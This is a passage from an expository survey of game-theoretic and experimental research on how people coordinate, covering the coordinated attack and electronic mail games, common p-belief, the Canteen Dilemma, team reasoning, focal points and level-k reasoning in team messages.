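Part of the difference is that people can say more than what they intend to do. Agranov describes a 2019 experiment by Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser on a two-player game in which the players had no conflict over where to coordinate. Free messages helped because they conveyed attitudes as well as intentions, and partners took both into account. In this simple task, fixed messages worked just as well as free ones if they had two parts, but not if they had only one.

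Attitudes matter more when people differ in how much they care. Agranov also reports a 2020 experiment by Hu and colleagues on a Battle of the Sexes in which each player privately knew how much she would gain from getting her way. Players exaggerated how much they cared, but talking still helped. When two players sent different messages, they most often chose the outcome preferred by the one who claimed to care more. With free conversation, they coordinated 85 per cent of the time, and their payoffs almost doubled.

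Conversation also lets people appeal to fairness. According to Crawford's survey, when people in Alvin Roth's experiments could bargain freely, talking focused their expectations on one or two fair ways to divide the gains. Ana and Ben could do something similar by agreeing to toss a coin or take turns. Either plan would bring them together every time and treat them equally, but they cannot propose it if they can only name a café. Crawford suspects that people who can use ordinary language solve such problems much better than Farrell's and Rabin's models allow.

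Some evidence suggests that people do make joint plans when they can talk freely. In Moreno and Wooders, *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, participants had a plain conversation before playing a simple game. In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomise do so independently, but these participants' choices were correlated. Moreno and Wooders conclude that it was wrong to treat them as acting individually.

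## Levels of knowledge when messages can be lost

In the experiments described so far, every message arrived, and both players knew that it would. But messages between teammates can get lost. Halpern and Moses analysed this problem for networks of computers in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), but their definitions apply equally well to people.

### Orders of knowledge

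A group has shared knowledge of order 1 of a fact if everyone in it knows the fact. It has shared knowledge of order 2 if everyone also knows that everyone knows it. In general, order n + 1 means that everyone knows that the group has shared knowledge of order n. The fact is common knowledge if the group has shared knowledge of every order.

A single level of knowledge can be decisive in the dirty faces game, where each player sees everyone's type except her own. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only players and both are of type X. Each sees the other, so both know that there is at least one X. But Ana does not know her own type. If she is not an X, Ben sees no X, so she cannot be sure Ben knows that there is at least one.

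When someone announces that there is at least one X, neither Ana nor Ben learns anything new about the types. But Ana now knows that Ben knows there is at least one X, so when he says that he cannot tell his own type, she can work out that she is an X. Telling each of them privately would not have helped. Halpern and Moses show that k players of type X need shared knowledge of order k to solve the puzzle, and that without the announcement they have only order k − 1.

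### The coordinated attack

Some tasks need more than any finite order of knowledge. In a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

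Suppose Ana and Ben are the generals, and the messenger happens to get through every time. Ana's first message proposes an attack at dawn.

| Messages delivered | Order of shared knowledge of the plan | What is still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ana does not know that Ben has her message |
| 2 | 2 | Ben does not know that Ana has his confirmation |
| 3 | 3 | Ana does not know that Ben has her reply to it |

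As with Ana's and Ben's texts about coffee, each delivered message adds one order of knowledge, and the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some number were enough, and let n be the smallest. The sender of message n has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must attack even if it did not arrive. So n − 1 messages would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of n.

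*Common knowledge revisited* sets out the two general theorems behind this result. If a procedure guarantees that the generals attack together, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. And if messages may fail to arrive, communication cannot create common knowledge that would not have existed without it. So the only procedure that never leaves one general to attack alone is one in which neither ever attacks.

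### The electronic mail game

These generals require certainty before they act, which real teams seldom do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaces this requirement with probabilities and payoffs, and the generals still fail to coordinate. The version below comes from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014).

The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only Ana finds out which. If the enemy is weak, her computer sends a message to Ben's. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε (epsilon) of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Ana and Ben cannot influence the exchange, and each sees only how many messages their own computer sent. Then they choose. Attacking a strong enemy costs a general 2 whatever the other does. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs are:

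| | Attack | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Hold | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a Stag Hunt. If a general believes that the other will attack with probability p, attacking yields p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than 2/3.

Suppose that ε is 1 per cent. When the enemy is weak, the computers then send 100 messages on average before the exchange stops, so the generals usually reach a high order of shared knowledge. They should hold all the same:

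1. If the enemy is strong, Ana knows it and holds.
2. If Ben has received nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, because the other possibility is that the first message got lost. He holds.
3. Suppose Ana's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which has a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that Ben has her message is therefore 0.0099/0.0199, or 49.7 per cent. If he does not have it, he holds, by step 2. She is less than 2/3 sure that he will attack, so she holds.
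4. Suppose Ben has received one message and no answer to his confirmation. By the same calculation, it is slightly more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. Ana is then in the position described in step 3 and holds, so he holds too.
5. The argument repeats for two messages, three messages and any higher number.

The probability in step 3 is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is below one half however small ε is. A more reliable network makes the exchange longer but doesn't change the result. Rationalizability rules out attacking altogether in this game, although it rules out neither action in an ordinary Stag Hunt.

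Rubinstein called the result paradoxical because he doubted that two people who had exchanged a great many messages would behave so differently from two people with common knowledge. He suspected that the theory goes wrong because it uses mathematical induction, which people do not use when they reason. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups whose members meet in public but never all at once.

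### High probability instead of certainty

The generals in the mail game are certain of a great deal, but they have too little confidence at one point in the chain. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced the concept of common p-belief, which identifies this problem. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, define a fact as common p-belief if each person gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to all the others doing so, and so on without end.

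Monderer and Samet proved that the following test is equivalent to checking the endless list, which nobody can do. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and leads everyone to believe the fact with probability at least p.

The table applies this test to four ways of spreading the news that the enemy is weak. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and each general attacks only if p is greater than 2/3.

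| How the news spreads | Highest common p-belief | Average payoff from attacking at that confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic confirmations until one gets lost | 49.7% | −0.51 |
| One message from Ana, with no reply | 99% | 0.97 |
| A loudspeaker that each general separately has a 99% chance of hearing | 99% | 0.97 |
| A loudspeaker that both are certain to hear | 100% | 1 |

In the second row, the p-evident event is the arrival of Ana's message. When it arrives, Ben is certain of it and Ana is 99 per cent sure, so she can attack once she has sent it and he can attack once he has received it. They can do this with shared knowledge of only order 1, whereas after 50 automatic messages they would have shared knowledge of about order 49 and neither could safely attack.

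So confirmations that should reassure the generals instead keep them from attacking. If Ana expects no reply, she learns nothing from not getting one and can rely on the network. But when she expects a reply and none comes, her message may well have been lost. Since every exchange ends with a missing reply, one of the generals is always in this position.

A public announcement avoids the problem because one event informs both generals at once. With these payoffs, even an imperfect announcement is enough if each general has more than a two-thirds chance of hearing it and both know this. But an announcement only makes a joint attack possible. The generals are then in an ordinary Stag Hunt, and each still needs a reason to expect the other to attack.

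### Generals who reason only a few steps

The induction also requires each general to believe that the other has followed it as far as she has. Strzalecki instead models generals who think in levels. His level-0 generals attack regardless of the messages they get.

In the simple level-k model, where each general expects the other to be exactly one level lower, the induction eventually stops. At level k, Ana attacks if her computer has sent more than k/2 messages. She needs two messages at level 2 and eleven at level 20, so no number of messages is enough at every level.

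In the cognitive hierarchy, each general allows for the other being at any lower level, and Strzalecki proves that some finite number of messages is then enough for generals at every level to attack. With ε at 1 per cent and an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, that number is very small. Without a confirmation, a level-2 Ana thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Ben is at level 0 and will attack even if he hasn't received her message. This raises her confidence that he will attack from 49.7 to 69.8 per cent, just enough for her to attack. At higher levels Ana does not attack without a confirmation, but those levels are rare enough that Ben, once he has her message, can be at least 90 per cent sure that she will attack. He then attacks at every level, and so does Ana once she has a single confirmation.

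Strzalecki's result depends heavily on how level-0 generals behave. If they chose at random, as they do in most level-k models, no higher level would attack, whatever the messages. The result requires level-0 generals to attack more than two thirds of the time, or at least to do so after some fixed number of messages. It still holds with some perfect reasoners in the population, as long as they make up less than a third of it and know this. Limited reasoning therefore lets the generals coordinate an attack only if level-0 generals are already inclined to act on the news.

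In an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, which Strzalecki describes, people played a version of the mail game several times with changing partners and a cap on the number of messages. In the early rounds, very few people held back from attacking, and nobody who had seen six or more messages did. But with practice, people wanted more messages before attacking, until the number they wanted passed the cap and they could no longer coordinate. They may have learned how cautious other players were, or had more time to think the game through.

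### The butcher and the baker

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from a few levels of shared knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

In one story, a baker can earn a sure profit alone by selling dinner rolls, and a butcher can do the same by selling chicken wings. They can also make hot dogs together, which pays more when the price is high, but only if both choose to. The participant learns that today's price is high. The researchers vary what she learns about her partner's knowledge.

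In one version, from Krafft, Baker and colleagues' *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016), each person earns 1.1 if both make hot dogs on a good day, 1 by working alone, and nothing by trying to make hot dogs without the other. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is more than 91 per cent likely to join in.

The table shows how many people chose to work together. The figures for the original experiment come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. Those for a 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues come from *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, a page in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

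| What the baker learns | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The messenger cannot say what the butcher knows | About 10% | 39% |
| The butcher knows the price, but not that she knows it | Just under half | 43% |
| The butcher also knows that she knows it, but not that she is aware of this | Just under half | 55% |
| A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone | Highest of the four | 70% |

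In the original experiment, the extra level of knowledge in the third row made almost no difference, while the loudspeaker made a large one. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people represent common knowledge as a separate category. The replication supports the order of the conditions but gives less support to this conclusion, because the loudspeaker added 15 percentage points and the extra level of knowledge added 12. The replication is also a weak test, because only 247 participants remained after 345 were excluded.

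People also took much more risk than the payoffs justify. If just under half of partners join in, trying for hot dogs yields about 0.5 on average, half of what a person gets by working alone. Krafft and colleagues report that changing the payoffs did not seem to change people's choices.

### Comparing levels with common p-belief

Krafft and colleagues compared four models of the original data. Two were iterated-reasoning models. In the first, a player at each level chose the best response to the level below. In the second, a player at each level cooperated with a probability that depended on the level below. The other two models used common p-belief. A "rational" player cooperated only if the common p-belief she perceived was above the 91 per cent threshold, while a "matching" player cooperated with a probability equal to the common p-belief she perceived. A matching player who perceived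 common 0.5-belief, for example, would try for hot dogs half the time, although this loses money on average.

The matching model fitted best. The rational p-belief model was too extreme, because its players either always cooperate in a given condition or never do. Both p-belief models predict the same amount of cooperation in the two middle conditions, because common p-belief is set by the weakest point in the chain of beliefs, and in both conditions the participant has the same doubt at some level of the chain. In an iterated model, moving the doubt to another level generally changes the choice. Krafft and colleagues found no version of the iterated model that made the middle conditions equal and still fitted the other two.

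This evidence is suggestive at best. The model had only four percentages to fit, and Krafft and colleagues chose one number in it and their reading of an ambiguous condition partly because those choices improved the fit. The second-best model was the iterated one with probabilities, at level 3. Its main fault was that it did not predict equal results in the middle conditions. In the replication, those conditions were 12 percentage points apart, but with roughly 60 people in each, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so the replication does not settle the matter.

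### Coffee before nine

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested many more levels by building them into the rules of a game, so players didn't have to follow a long sentence about who knows what. In their Canteen Dilemma, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Each must choose between the canteen and the office without talking to the other.

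Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that she is early enough for the canteen, but her colleague may be arriving at 9:00. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both of them are early enough, which is shared knowledge of order 1. Arriving at 8:30 gives order 2, and each ten minutes earlier adds another order, but the fact never becomes common knowledge. If going to the canteen is safe at 8:10, her colleague must also go at 8:20, so she must go at 8:30, and so on up to 9:00, when going is forbidden. The two can therefore be sure of never missing each other only if they always go to the office.

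The 680 participants recruited online started with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds in pairs. After each choice, they stated how certain they were that the colleague had made the same one. Each round then cost them some of the bonus:

| Outcome | Cost at the highest stated certainty | Cost at the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the canteen | $0.01 | $0.69 |
| Both in their offices | $0.02 | $1.39 |
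| One in each place | $9.21 | $1.39 |

Two players who always went to the office and said they were certain would each keep $9.80. The average player kept $2.36. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left. Bolander and colleagues also ran the game with two groups of artificial intelligence students, one of 80 and one of 42, who played up to 30 rounds for no real money. The groups kept 27 and 24 per cent of their starting amounts, respectively.

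About 90 per cent of people who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. Nearly half of the pairs in which someone arrived at 8:50 therefore missed each other. People did not learn to avoid these failures. The online players chose the canteen slightly less often after a failure, but later failures then happened at earlier arrival times.

Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked when it would be safe to go to the canteen if the two could agree on a time beforehand. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time, and about three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. In response to another question, 89 per cent said it would be common knowledge at 8:10 that both had arrived before 9:00. Some of them may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, so the answers to the first question are better evidence of a misunderstanding.

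The players may have chosen reasonably despite their losses. Given how the others behaved, someone who arrived at 8:40 and went to her office would have missed her colleague more than two times in three. No player could solve this problem by changing only her own choice, and the players had no chance to agree on a rule. Their stated certainty is harder to defend, because the online players lost $1.59 per round on average, more than anyone can lose in a round by stating the lowest certainty.

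### Whether people climb the levels

In the Canteen Dilemma, by far the largest change in choices came between arrival times of 8:50 and 8:40. 8:40 is the latest arrival time at which a player knows that both have arrived in time. Further orders of knowledge had little effect on choices, although people's stated certainty rose slowly the earlier they arrived. This suggests that people don't work through the levels one at a time, because each additional order would then matter until they lost track. They seem to notice whether their partner knows, but beyond that they treat a few levels of knowledge much like common knowledge.

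De Freitas and colleagues found both halves of this pattern when they asked people to judge what others know. In one of their studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. After each cartoon, they judged whether a statement with 18 layers of knowledge about knowledge, too many for anyone to follow, was justified. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent said it was. When each had seen it from behind a bookshelf, 17.5 per cent still did, though neither guard had reason to think that the other knew about the spill. Even two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the studies, crediting the characters with a level of knowledge they lacked, until the third noticed.

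A public event can give people common knowledge, which a long exchange of confirmations cannot, and people recognise such an event without counting levels of knowledge. Halpern and Moses mention two ordinary sources of common knowledge, taken from the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Catherine Marshall. One is belonging to a community. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means. The other is being present together when something happens. A team that trains together and holds its briefings in one room has both.

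Teams that work apart have to act on less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses point out that it can be safe to treat something as common knowledge when it is not, as long as nothing later contradicts the assumption. Colleagues who always arrived by 8:30 could safely treat meeting in the canteen as a standing arrangement. In the experiment, this assumption fails because some colleagues arrive at 9:00.

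## Reasoning as a team instead of about teammates

In Hi-Lo, Ana and Ben each have a reason to choose High only if they expect the other to choose it, and more steps of reasoning never break this circle. In theories of team reasoning, Ana avoids the circle by asking what the two of them should do, instead of what she should do given what Ben will do, and then doing her part. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the two main versions of this idea.

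### From "we" to High

As Gold and Colman explain it, the reasoning in Hi-Lo goes like this:

1. Ana identifies with the pair, meaning that she thinks of herself and Ben as one unit with one aim.
2. She looks for the combination of actions that is best for the pair. This is (High, High), and no other combination is as good.
3. She believes that Ben is reasoning in the same way.
4. She therefore does her part in that combination and chooses High.

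Step 3 is a belief about how Ben reasons. Ana does not have to work out what he expects her to do, or what he thinks she expects of him.

The same steps lead to Stag in the Stag Hunt. In the Battle of the Sexes, the reasoning stops at step 2 because meeting at the boxing match and meeting at the ballet are equally good for the pair.

Identifying with the pair is also different from caring about Ben, since generosity does not break the circle in Hi-Lo.

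### Doubt about the partner

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what Ana should do if she is unsure of step 3. Bacharach treats thinking in terms of "we" as a matter of psychology, and ω (omega) is the probability that any given player thinks this way. A team reasoner chooses the plan with the best average result for the team, taking into account that some partners may not follow it.

Suppose each hunter in the Stag Hunt identifies with the pair with probability ω and otherwise hunts hare, and that the pair's payoff is the sum of the two hunters' payoffs. If everyone who identifies hunts stag, the pair gets 18 when both identify, 8 when only one does and 14 when neither does. The pair's expected payoff is then 14 − 12ω + 16ω², which is more than the 14 they would get by always hunting hare if ω is greater than 3/4. A hunter who reasons as an individual must be more than 7/8 confident that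 the other will hunt stag.

Under Bacharach's theory, a team member may have to lower her own payoff to raise the team's. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the other player gets 5. A team reasoner who cares about the total will cooperate even if she is certain that her partner won't, because the total will then be 5 instead of 2.

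Sugden rejects this. In his theory, people reason as a team only for mutual benefit, and only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. This may seem to bring back the circle, since Ana and Ben each need assurance that the other will reason as a team member. The assurance therefore has to come from outside their reasoning about each other. Gold and Colman's examples are a loudspeaker announcement and an existing convention.

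Sugden later relaxed the theory so that a convention can count as a team solution if it gives everyone more than they could guarantee alone. But (Low, Low) passes that test, so this version no longer explains why people choose High.

### Focal points and imagined bargains

People can also coordinate when no option is better than another. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. Schelling called such options focal points, because they stand out from the rest.

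Margaret Gilbert has argued that people do not have a reason to choose an option just because it stands out. Ana has a reason to go to the station only if she expects Ben to go there. Level-k models supply this expectation by assuming that level-0 players pick whatever stands out and that higher-level players predict this. Team reasoners instead look for a rule that would bring them together if both followed it.

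These explanations make different predictions when the option that comes to mind is not the one that helps people coordinate. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) describes an experiment by Judith Mehta and colleagues in which people who had to name the same whole number as a partner tended to say 1. When people could name any number they liked, 1 was not the most common answer. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports similar differences between free choices and attempts to coordinate. People's guesses about what others would pick also differed from the choices people made when they had to coordinate. Still, level-k models in which level-0 players pick the eye-catching option did well in many of the games in both studies.

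Focal points can also fail in a way that is hard to reconcile with team reasoning. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes an experiment by Vincent Crawford and colleagues in which students in Chicago chose between the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, and the AT&T Building. Pairs usually coordinated when both buildings paid the two players equally. When each player earned slightly more at a different building, pairs did no better than chance. The Sears Tower was equally famous in both cases, so a team reasoner should still have been able to use it to coordinate.

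The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater propose a related theory called virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what they would agree on if they could negotiate, and then act as if they had agreed. In Hi-Lo the agreement is obvious, so nobody needs to speak. Gold and Colman object that this does not explain why Ana should expect Ben to keep a bargain they never made. They borrow the point from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract.

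### Games that separate the explanations

Hi-Lo cannot show whether people reason as a team, because level-k models also predict that players will choose High. Researchers therefore need games in which team reasoning and level-k models predict different choices.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose one of five cards. Four are worth 10 and one is worth 9, and they are paid only if they choose the same card. None of the tens stands out. If both choose a ten, they have a one in four chance of matching, so they get 2.5 on average. If both choose the nine, they get 9, so team reasoners should choose the nine. A level-1 player expects her partner to choose each card with probability 1/5. A ten then gives her 2 on average and the nine gives her 1.8, so she chooses a ten.

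Bardsley and colleagues used games like this in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Faillo and colleagues report that large majorities in Amsterdam chose the card that was best for the team, but people in Nottingham chose all the cards about equally often. The Nottingham result fits neither theory. In the same session, the players had also coordinated on labels, which differed between the two cities. In Amsterdam, the best label was often the odd one out, which may have prompted people to notice the nine. Across all the games, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the cognitive hierarchy.

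Bardsley and Ule point out another difficulty, which is that a player might choose the nine without any team reasoning. She might think of the cards as just two options, "a ten" and "the nine", and imagine a partner who picks between those at random. The nine would then give her 4.5 on average, and any particular ten only 1.25.

To avoid this problem, they tested a game that the economist Herbert Gintis had proposed. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount, and if not, both lose the larger number. The pair does best if both choose 10. But a player who expects her partner to choose at random should choose 2 or 3, because she would then lose 5.2 on average, compared with 8 if she chose 10. Players at higher levels also choose 2 or 3.

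Of the 44 participants, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When the same people played with a computer that chose its number at random, only 14 per cent chose 10. So most people who chose 10 with a human partner were not simply responding to random play. Participants also responded poorly to random play, since their most common choice with the computer was 1, which is always a worse bet than 2. Someone trying to respond to random play from a human partner might make a similar mistake and not choose 2 or 3, so the 7 per cent may understate how many people were trying to do this.

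Bardsley and Ule then used three versions in which the best number was harder to find. In one, matching on a prime number paid its full value and any other number paid half, which made 7 the best choice. About half of the participants chose the best number for the team in each version. That number was different each time, so they could not simply have been attracted to 10. Participants also played with a computer that always chose the best number for the team. Of the 35 people who chose differently with the two partners, 26 chose a lower number with the person than with the computer. Doubt about the human partner may have made them more cautious.

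### When people abandon the best joint plan

Payoffs can strongly affect whether people act as team reasoners. Faillo and colleagues tested this with 126 students in Trento, who played 18 games without learning the results until the end. Each game had three options. Two were mirror images, so that if one gave Ana €10 and Ben €9, the other gave her €9 and him €10. The third was unlike either of them. The players got nothing unless they chose the same option. Team reasoners should always choose the odd one out, because it is the only option that both players can easily identify. In nine of the games, level-k reasoners should avoid it.

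In one game, the odd one out paid one player €8 and the other €7, while each of the two mirror-image options paid one player €10 and the other €9. Only 1.6 per cent of participants chose the odd one out. If the rest had divided evenly between the other two options, pairs would have matched slightly less than half the time and earned about €4.60 each on average. Both players would have earned more by choosing the odd one out together, but each of the other options offered both of them more for matching.

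In another game, the odd one out paid both players equally, while each of the other options favoured one of them. 88.9 per cent of people chose the odd one out, although level-k reasoners should not. Across all the games, people were more likely to choose the odd one out if it paid the players equally, and less likely if both other options paid each player at least as much as it did.

Team reasoning correctly predicted whether people would choose the odd one out more often than chance in 11 of the 18 games, and level-k reasoning did so in 12. Both were wrong in two games. Most participants made the level-k choice in some games and the team choice in others, so they did not divide clearly into team reasoners and individual reasoners. Faillo and colleagues, who include Sugden himself, conclude that no single theory is likely to explain how people coordinate.

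Colman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from two experiments on games with no obvious best outcome. Level-1 reasoning was the most common, especially in the more complicated games, but some people reasoned as a team. Most people considered at least two kinds of reasoning before choosing. Faillo and colleagues suspect that these games were too difficult for many participants, which would make simple choices more common.

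### Friends and strangers

If people reason as a team because they identify with a group, those who feel closer to their partners should do it more. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) first tried to create this closeness online. Some of their 632 participants read a text full of words like "we" and "our", had partners with the same nationality and political preference, and shared a lottery with them. None of this made them feel noticeably closer to their partners. But people who felt closer made slightly more team choices in games with cards like those described above. The correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in those choices.

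In a laboratory experiment, Thom and colleagues asked participants to bring a friend, then paired them with either that friend or a stranger. Friends rated their closeness to their partners at 4.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.2 for strangers. But friends did no better in the games. Out of 20 card choices, pairs of friends matched 4.6 times on average and pairs of strangers 5.2 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

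Thom and colleagues then grouped participants by their patterns of choices:

| Pattern of choices | Friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the team | 20.6% | 46.4% |
| Highest number | 58.8% | 40.0% |
| Lowest number or odd one out | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Friends seem to have tried to predict each other instead. Their choices depended on whether they thought their partner cared more about matching or about the size of the prize, while strangers' choices depended on how close they felt to their partner. But friends were no better than strangers at judging what their partner cared about.

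The percentages need some caution because Thom and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing the results. Friends and strangers made almost the same number of team choices on average, about 10 out of 20. The groupings suggest that friends and strangers approached the games differently, but they don't show that friends made fewer team choices overall.

### Making a shared goal obvious

A team may also need to see that it has a goal. *Team reasoning* (Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. The first player can end the game by taking €8 and leaving €2 for her partner. If she passes, the amounts double, and her partner can take €16 and leave her €4. Each further pass doubles the amounts again, and after four passes the first player gets €128 and her partner €32.

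A selfish player should not make the fourth pass, because it reduces her payoff from €64 to €32. Her partner can predict this and should end the game one move earlier. By the same reasoning, the player who moves first should end it immediately. In experiments, people usually pass at least once.

Graf Lambsdorff and colleagues compared this game with two versions that had the same average payoffs. In one, the players had a chance of winning a shared prize of €200, of which €160 went to whoever ended the game. The chance started at 5 per cent and doubled with each pass. The other version had the same odds and prizes but described the players as footballers on the same side, who could either shoot or pass the ball. In all, 323 students took part, each in only one version. Each player could pass up to twice:

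| Version | Average passes by the player who moved first | Average passes by the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary centipede game | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Shared prize | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| Football | 1.95 | 1.81 |

In the football version, everyone passed at the first opportunity, so the partner's average of 1.81 passes means that 81 per cent also made the fourth pass. No belief about the other player could make that pass worthwhile for a selfish player, because the game then ends. Generosity could explain the fourth pass, but not why people passed more often in this version, since the average payoffs were the same in all three versions.

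People in the shared-prize and football versions also expected their partners to pass more often. Even after Graf Lambsdorff and colleagues allowed for these expectations, people passed more often than in the ordinary game. The researchers also found a high level of cooperation among football fans who played the football version in Bavarian beer gardens during the 2014 World Cup.

These results suggest that a visible shared goal encourages people to work as a team. The shared-prize version is the cleaner test, though its effect was smaller. Everyone who knows football also knows that a player far from the net should usually pass, so people in the football version may have been following that custom.

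### Whether identifying with a team can be rational

Gold and Colman argue that once a person identifies with a team, it is rational for her to do her part in the best joint plan. It is harder to say whether she was rational to identify with the team. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rationality should address this question. Ana can see that she and Ben could achieve more as a unit than she could alone, which seems to give her a reason to join.

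The difficulty is deciding whose goals should settle the question. If Ana judges the team by her own goals, she has already assumed that the individual comes first. Gold and Colman compare this with a person deciding whether to do what she wants now or what is best over her whole life. Most people think the whole life matters more, even though they make every decision at a particular moment. Likewise, individual goals need not come first just because individuals make the decisions.

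Judging the team from a neutral point of view does not solve the problem either, because Ana would still need a reason to care about that point of view. Gold and Colman conclude that the case for identifying with a team probably has to come from morality. This seriously limits any attempt to prove that rational players must choose High. It matters less for explaining real teams, whose members may identify with each other without reasoning their way to it.

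### What choices can show about reasoning

Even someone who clearly makes the team's choice may be reasoning as an individual. If Ana thinks Ben is more than 1/3 likely to choose High because he reasons as a team member, High is also her best response as an individual. In Gintis's game, she might choose 10 because she expects the largest prize to attract most people. Against Bardsley and Ule's participants, she would have been right to choose 10, since it was the only number that made money on average.

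A level-k model could produce the same choices if its level-0 players started with the team's best plan. Faillo and colleagues object that this would make the level-k explanation trivial, because team reasoning alone would explain the choices.

This is also the main problem for the claim that good teams coordinate well because of iterated reasoning. When the best plan is obvious, people can coordinate by looking for it and trusting their teammates to do the same, and more levels of reasoning need not improve the result. When the best plan is hard to see or favours some members over others, people often try to predict each other, but in the Trento games this frequently led them to miss a plan that would have paid them both more.

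## Evidence from people who talk and work in teams

When people have to persuade a teammate in writing, they give reasons that their choices alone would not reveal. Economists have used such messages to study how deeply people reason and whose reasoning prevails. Other researchers have studied working teams, such as flight crews and surgical teams. Both kinds of evidence bear on the claim that good teams benefit from repeated communication and nested reasoning.

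### Reading levels of reasoning from messages

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, introduced the intra-team communication method, which works as follows:

1. The researchers pair people at random into anonymous teams of two, who split their earnings equally.
2. Each teammate suggests a choice for the team and writes a message to justify it, without having heard from the other.
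3. The teammates exchange their suggestions and messages.
4. Each makes a final choice, and a computer picks one of the two at random as the team's.

The partner's final choice counts half the time, so each player has a reason to explain her thinking as convincingly as she can. Two coders then read the messages. They first use only the words to record the fewest steps of reasoning that a message clearly contains, and what its writer expects from players who do not think strategically. They then look at the suggested choice too, and record the most steps that would fit both the message and the choice.

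Burchardi and Penczynski used the method in a guessing contest in which the team closest to two thirds of the average wins. Penczynski's *Persuasion* (2015) gives an example from the same data. One player suggested 77 and admitted there was no logic behind it. The partner suggested 23, explaining that other people would probably pick 30 to 40 and that the team should aim for about two thirds of that. After they read each other's messages, the first player chose 27 and the partner chose 25.

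Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the experiment with students at the University of Virginia:

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 84 | 72 |
| Average suggested choice | 43.9 | 36.6 |
| Average that participants expected from non-strategic players | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Participants at level 0 | 20% | 15% |
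| Average suggestion of level-0 participants | 62.4 | 49.8 |

The students in Virginia suggested lower numbers than the original participants, and their average was almost the same as in Nagel's contests. But both groups expected about the same numbers from non-strategic (level-0) players. In both experiments, these expectations were statistically indistinguishable from what the level-0 players actually suggested. The replication is a weak test of this match, because it had only 11 level-0 players and 35 messages that revealed an expectation.

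These results give some support to the usual assumption that level-0 guesses average about 50. They also show that some participants really are level-0 players, and that such players are not just imagined by others. The coders found few signs of deep reasoning. No message in the replication clearly contained more than two steps of reasoning, and even on the most generous reading only 12 of the 72 participants took three or four.

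The method produced a different result in the 11–20 game. Two players each pick a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus a bonus of 20 if their number is exactly one below the other player's. A non-strategic player would presumably take 20, so a level-1 player picks 19, a level-2 player picks 18, and so on. Jacob Goeree and colleagues changed the game by putting the numbers in a row of boxes:

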